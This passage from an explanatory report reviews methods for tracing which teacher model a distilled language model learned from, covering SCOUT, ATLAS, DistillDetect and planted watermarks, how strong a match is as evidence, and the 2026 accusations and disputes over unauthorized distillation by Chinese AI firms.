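Teacher tracing assumes that a student still writes like its teacher on prompts it did not train on. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this on three released students, using their answers to difficult math and science questions. For each sentence, they compared the probabilities that the teacher, the distilled student and the student before distillation assigned to it.

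They called a sentence a teacher sentence if the teacher gave it a clearly higher probability than the original student did. They called it a boosted sentence if those two probabilities were similar but the distilled student's was different, usually higher. The other two types were sentences to which the original student gave the higher probability and sentences to which all three models gave similar probabilities.

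On average, teacher sentences and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the answers. Students therefore keep some of their teacher's habits on new questions. But boosted sentences are little help in identifying the teacher, because the original student could have written them about as readily as the teacher.

Teacher sentences were most common near the beginning of an answer, where the student analyzes the question and plans its approach. Jang and colleagues found a similar early concentration when they examined grammar. The first 500 characters of a response, with formatting removed, retained about 90% of the shift toward the true teacher that SCOUT measured in the first 2,000 characters of the original text.

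A capable model may give high probabilities to good sentences even if it did not teach the student, so Liu and colleagues also tested a false teacher. When they repeated the analysis of a student of R1 with GPT-OSS-120B in R1's place, teacher sentences became the least common type. This suggests that the method can help identify a teacher, but the test covered only one student and two candidate teachers.

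Students can also keep the trace through later training. Jang and colleagues followed thirteen series of public models, which had five different teachers among them, from before distillation through later stages such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. At every stage after distillation, the model was closer to its documented teacher, relative to the other candidates, than it had been before distillation.

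The trace can also survive when a student has two teachers. Dream-7B, a model that fills in a passage gradually instead of writing from left to right, was trained on responses from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its grammar moved toward that of both teachers and stayed closer to theirs in four later versions.

These measurements are weaker evidence than correct verdicts. The researchers knew the teachers in advance, and a model can move closer to its teacher while remaining closer to another candidate. Later training can also erase the trace, so a model may have had a teacher even if the test finds none.

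## Undisclosed training and the charge of unauthorized distillation

Most commercial developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot check whether a tracing method has identified the right teacher. Two research groups have still applied their methods to models whose training data is undisclosed. Ko and colleagues looked for the model family that each model most resembles, and Rawat and colleagues ran DistillDetect on models of uncertain origin.

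### Which family a model resembles

Ko and colleagues used ATLAS, the system that produced their authorship results. ATLAS trains a set of small add-ons for one ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-7B, with one add-on for each family of possible authors. Each add-on makes Qwen better at predicting that family's text. An investigator runs the suspect model's text through Qwen with each add-on in turn and compares the token likelihoods. The investigator needs only text from the suspect model, because Qwen computes all the likelihoods.

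For teacher tracing, the researchers trained add-ons for GPT, Claude and Gemini on short news, encyclopedia, academic and review texts. They scored each of the suspect's texts as follows:

gain(k) = average log-likelihood per token with add-on k − average log-likelihood per token with no add-on

score(k) = (gain(k) − average gain(k) on outside texts) / spread of gain(k) on outside texts

The outside texts come from Mistral and Llama models, which belong to none of the three families. Subtracting their average keeps a family from scoring highest just because its add-on helps with almost any model's writing. The method attributes the text to the family with the highest score. The researchers also report a rejection rate, the share of texts that Qwen predicts best with no add-on.

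In a test on six public students whose developers name the teacher, two for each of three teacher families, the method assigned the most texts to the correct family every time. The correct family's share ranged from 63.3% to 93.6%, compared with 33% for guessing. Two of the students started from the same base model, Qwen3-8B, but one had a GPT teacher and the other a Gemini teacher. The method assigned 93.6% of the first student's texts to GPT and 63.3% of the second's to Gemini, so the base model alone cannot explain the results.

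Ko and colleagues then tested models with no reported teacher. They used Falcon3 and Granite for comparison, because nobody has reported that either model learned from any of the three families.

| Model (developer) | GPT | Claude | Gemini | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 41.5% | 27.8% | 30.6% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 90.6% | 9.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.AI) | 31.5% | 63.6% | 4.9% | 0.2% |
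| GLM-5.2 (Z.AI) | 15.2% | 84.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 14.8% | 85.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7-Turbo (MiniMax) | 6.2% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 (MiniMax) | 56.4% | 43.6% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grok-4.7 (xAI) | 92.2% | 7.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Falcon3-7B-Instruct (comparison) | 40.6% | 23.2% | 36.2% | 68.2% |
| Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct (comparison) | 37.7% | 18.7% | 43.7% | 74.6% |

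These percentages are shares of texts, not probabilities that a family was the teacher. A model whose texts were all slightly more like Claude's than like GPT's or Gemini's would score 100% for Claude, even if it had never been trained on any of Claude's output.

The rejection rates are some protection against this, since the two comparison models show that ATLAS does not always find a strong resemblance. But both are small models from late 2024, so their age or size may account for part of the difference. Rejection also does not track distillation closely. ATLAS rejected 30.2% of the texts from a Llama student known to have learned from GPT-5, but at most 1.5% of the texts from each of the twelve models with no reported teacher, including four South Korean models that most resembled GPT. Either all twelve learned from these families, directly or indirectly, or recent large models have come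 to write alike for other reasons.

The Claude results need particular care because ATLAS, which learned from older versions of each family, tended to mistake newer models for Claude in the main authorship tests. When both the versions and the kinds of text were new, it attributed 52.5% of Gemini's texts and 24.2% of GPT's to Claude. Those tests used five families and a different scoring rule, so the error may be smaller here. ATLAS also attributed DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok-4.7 to GPT, so it does not assign every recent model to Claude.

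### Case studies with a reference checkpoint

DistillDetect measures what changed between an earlier checkpoint and the current model, so a general likeness between two models should be less likely to produce a false match. Rawat and colleagues got their clearest result for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. With QwQ-32B-Preview as the reference, DeepSeek-R1 ranked well ahead of every other candidate on both sets of prompts. The release dates also fit, since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, after Alibaba released the preview in November 2024 and before it released QwQ-32B in March 2025.

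For DeepSeek-R1 itself, the researchers used DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller and older model, as the reference. OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top. The researchers also ran a test for o1, which uses unusually many special characters. They measured how well a model, relative to the reference, predicts o1's text in its original form and with those characters replaced by codes. A student of o1 should do better on the original.

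Four students trained on o1's text showed gaps in loss of 0.057 to 0.073 between the two forms. Among nine models that the researchers did not expect to have learned from o1, the largest gap was 0.037. DeepSeek-R1's gap was 0.937, about thirteen times the largest gap among the known students. This is consistent with o1's influence, but a gap so far outside the tested range may be largely due to the poor reference.

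Rawat and colleagues had no suitable reference model for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight models, so they used GPT-2 XL, from 2019. R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest as possible teachers. Read literally, this would mean that OpenAI distilled its Chinese rivals' models. The researchers point out that R1 and QwQ may have learned from o1, which is also a plausible teacher for GPT-OSS. They think the model ranked low because OpenAI hides o1's reasoning, which leaves DistillDetect little relevant text to compare.

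The researchers call these case studies preliminary and say they cannot support definitive conclusions. One of the six authors works at OpenAI, which helped fund the research and has an interest in whether DeepSeek learned from o1. The method was also less accurate on released models with a known teacher. The acceptance threshold that worked best on the researchers' own students gave only 53.6% correct decisions on these models, compared with 85.5% on the students.

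### Other explanations of a match

If a suspect model's text matches Claude's, its developer may have trained it on Claude's replies, or the true source may be missing from the pool of candidates. ATLAS chooses among only three families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, so it would attribute a student of DeepSeek-R1 to one of them. Sun and colleagues' classifier, which was not trained on Grok's text, attributed most of Grok's responses to ChatGPT, and ATLAS attributed 92.2% of a later Grok model's texts to GPT. Grok may have learned from GPT, or GPT may be the closest of the available options.

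A developer can also acquire a teacher's text without querying the teacher. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. Anyone who trains a model on a public dataset of this kind produces a student of o1 without using OpenAI's service. Web pages now contain AI-written text too. DistillDetect recognized the teacher of a small Qwen model trained on only 32 examples, but those examples were the student's entire fine-tuning data. A few AI-written pages among trillions of tokens would leave a much fainter trace.

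If one candidate teacher learned from another, a match may identify the wrong one. For example, if R1 learned from o1, a student of R1 might resemble o1, and a student of o1 might resemble R1.

Rewriting a teacher's answers can also make the teacher harder to trace. The Shanghai researchers had GPT-4o mini translate o1's answers, so a second model chose much of the wording. Rawat and colleagues say it is unclear whether their method would identify the original model, the rewriter, a mixture or neither. Modarres and colleagues found that changing layout and wording weakens attribution but leaves a substantial signal. An unusual prompt can also disguise a teacher. When Llama answered using a highly customized template, DistillDetect identified it as the teacher of only two of four students. Adding samples of the student's own replies to the prompts raised this to three.

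An experiment on conversations suggests that a model shown rewritten text tends to pick up the rewriter's style rather than the original writer's. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) had a second model continue a conversation that a first had begun, and the second model's replies moved toward the first model's style. When Tian rewrote the earlier turns in a third model's style, keeping their content, the replies moved toward the third model's style instead. The experiment tested imitation within a conversation, so training on rewritten text might work differently.

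The effect can also mislead investigators. A classifier could tell 97% of a DeepSeek model's replies from Claude Sonnet's when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation, but only 72% when DeepSeek had taken over from Claude. Investigators should therefore collect the suspected model's text in fresh conversations. Asking the model what it is does not help, since Tian found that the DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations.

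### How strong a match is as evidence

The strength of a match depends on how often the method wrongly accepts a teacher and how likely distillation was before the test. On math, SCOUT accepted the right teacher for 18 of 19 students and made no false acceptances when the researchers removed that teacher from the pool.

Zero errors in 19 trials do not imply an error rate of zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate f at which 19 clean results in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

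(1 − f)^19 = 0.05, so f ≈ 0.146

The true rate of false acceptance could therefore be as high as about 15%. Now suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a suspect learned from one of the candidates. Among 1,000 such suspects, 100 would be real students, and SCOUT would detect about 95 of them. At the upper bound, it would also accept a teacher for about 131 of the other 900:

probability of distillation given a match = 95 / (95 + 131) ≈ 42%

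So a match could leave distillation less likely than not, even though the test made no false acceptances. If the prior probability were 50%, perhaps because the provider had already seen suspicious traffic, the same match would raise the probability of distillation to about 87%. If the true false-acceptance rate were 1%, a match would raise the probability to 91% even with the 10% prior, but showing that the rate is no higher than 1% would take about 300 independent trials without an error.

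SCOUT's true rate could be higher than the 15% bound, because the bound assumes 19 independent trials and the students came from only four base models and three teachers. The researchers also knew that every student had learned from a single teacher immediately before the test, which is rarely true of a commercial model. Jang and colleagues recommend weighing a match alongside independent evidence of where the training data came from, rather than treating it as conclusive.

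### Marks planted by the provider

A provider can reduce the risk of false matches by watermarking its model's replies. Typically it uses a secret key to favor some words slightly over others that would do equally well. A student trained on enough watermarked text picks up the same bias, and the provider can test for it with the key.

Because the key is random, an unrelated model should share the preference only by chance, however similar its style or web data. The provider can therefore calculate the false-match rate from the test's design instead of estimating it from a few students. The provider also doesn't need a pool of rival candidates.

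Ordinary watermarks help identify marked text, but a student trained on that text may absorb them only weakly. Antidistillation fingerprinting, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is designed to make the mark detectable in the student itself. As the teacher generates text, the method uses a stand-in student to estimate which word choices will make the mark easiest to detect after training, and favors those.

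Planted marks can lower the quality of replies, a problem that teacher tracing avoids. Rawat and colleagues cite research showing that later training can often weaken or remove the marks. Jang and colleagues leave directly comparing how well planted marks and natural grammar survive the same later training or rewriting to future work.

A model may carry a mark even though its developer never broke an agreement with the provider. This can happen if a legitimate customer publishes marked replies and the developer trains on them. A separate key for each customer could show whose account the text came from, but not how it reached the developer.

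### Access records, terms and the law

A charge of unauthorized distillation requires two separate facts, that the student was trained on the teacher's outputs and that those outputs were obtained without permission. Evidence that permission was lacking comes from records of who queried the teacher and from the terms they had accepted.

The main public accusations rely on such records. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said this broke its terms of service and its regional restrictions, since it does not sell access to Claude in China.

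Anthropic linked the accounts to the three companies through IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other firms had seen the same activity. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic, and that request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's accounts redirected nearly half their traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

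These records are evidence of large-scale data collection, and the volume and repetitiveness of the prompts suggest the purpose was training. The records do not directly show which finished models learned from the data. Anthropic published a summary but not the logs, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

The ATLAS results partly fit Anthropic's account. Anthropic counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The Claude shares for MiniMax-M2.7-Turbo, Kimi-K2.6 and the two DeepSeek models fall in the same order. But three companies are a small sample, and the next MiniMax model leaned toward GPT. Anthropic also described campaigns aimed mainly at coding, reasoning and software tool use, while ATLAS judged ordinary prose.

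In September, the US government made a broader accusation in the NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026). The agencies named the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, often through resellers that hide the customer's identity and get around regional limits.

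The agencies list the American models that each company allegedly used, but do not show the records behind each list. They say that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, so DeepSeek cannot have used either to train the original R1. The agencies also list Gemini models among the sources for MiniMax and Moonshot, whereas ATLAS assigned almost none of either company's texts to Gemini. This result does not refute the allegation, because ATLAS picks one family per text and can miss a teacher that contributed less.

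Whether any of this broke the law is disputed. AsiaOne notes that distillation is not illegal in itself. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid training competing systems without permission. Breaking such terms is a breach of contract, which is different from stealing intellectual property.

US Commerce Department officials raised the possibility of theft with Chinese regulators at talks in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting on any conduct that amounted to theft, but made no concrete commitments.

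China's commerce ministry rejected the September accusations as groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use. Anthropic and the US agencies also accept that distillation can be legitimate, so the disagreement is mainly about how the Chinese companies got access and what they took.

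The ministry added that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. An American model that resembles a Chinese one could therefore be its student or its teacher, and the resemblance would be equally strong either way. To tell which, an investigator needs other evidence, such as release dates or an earlier checkpoint of one of the models.
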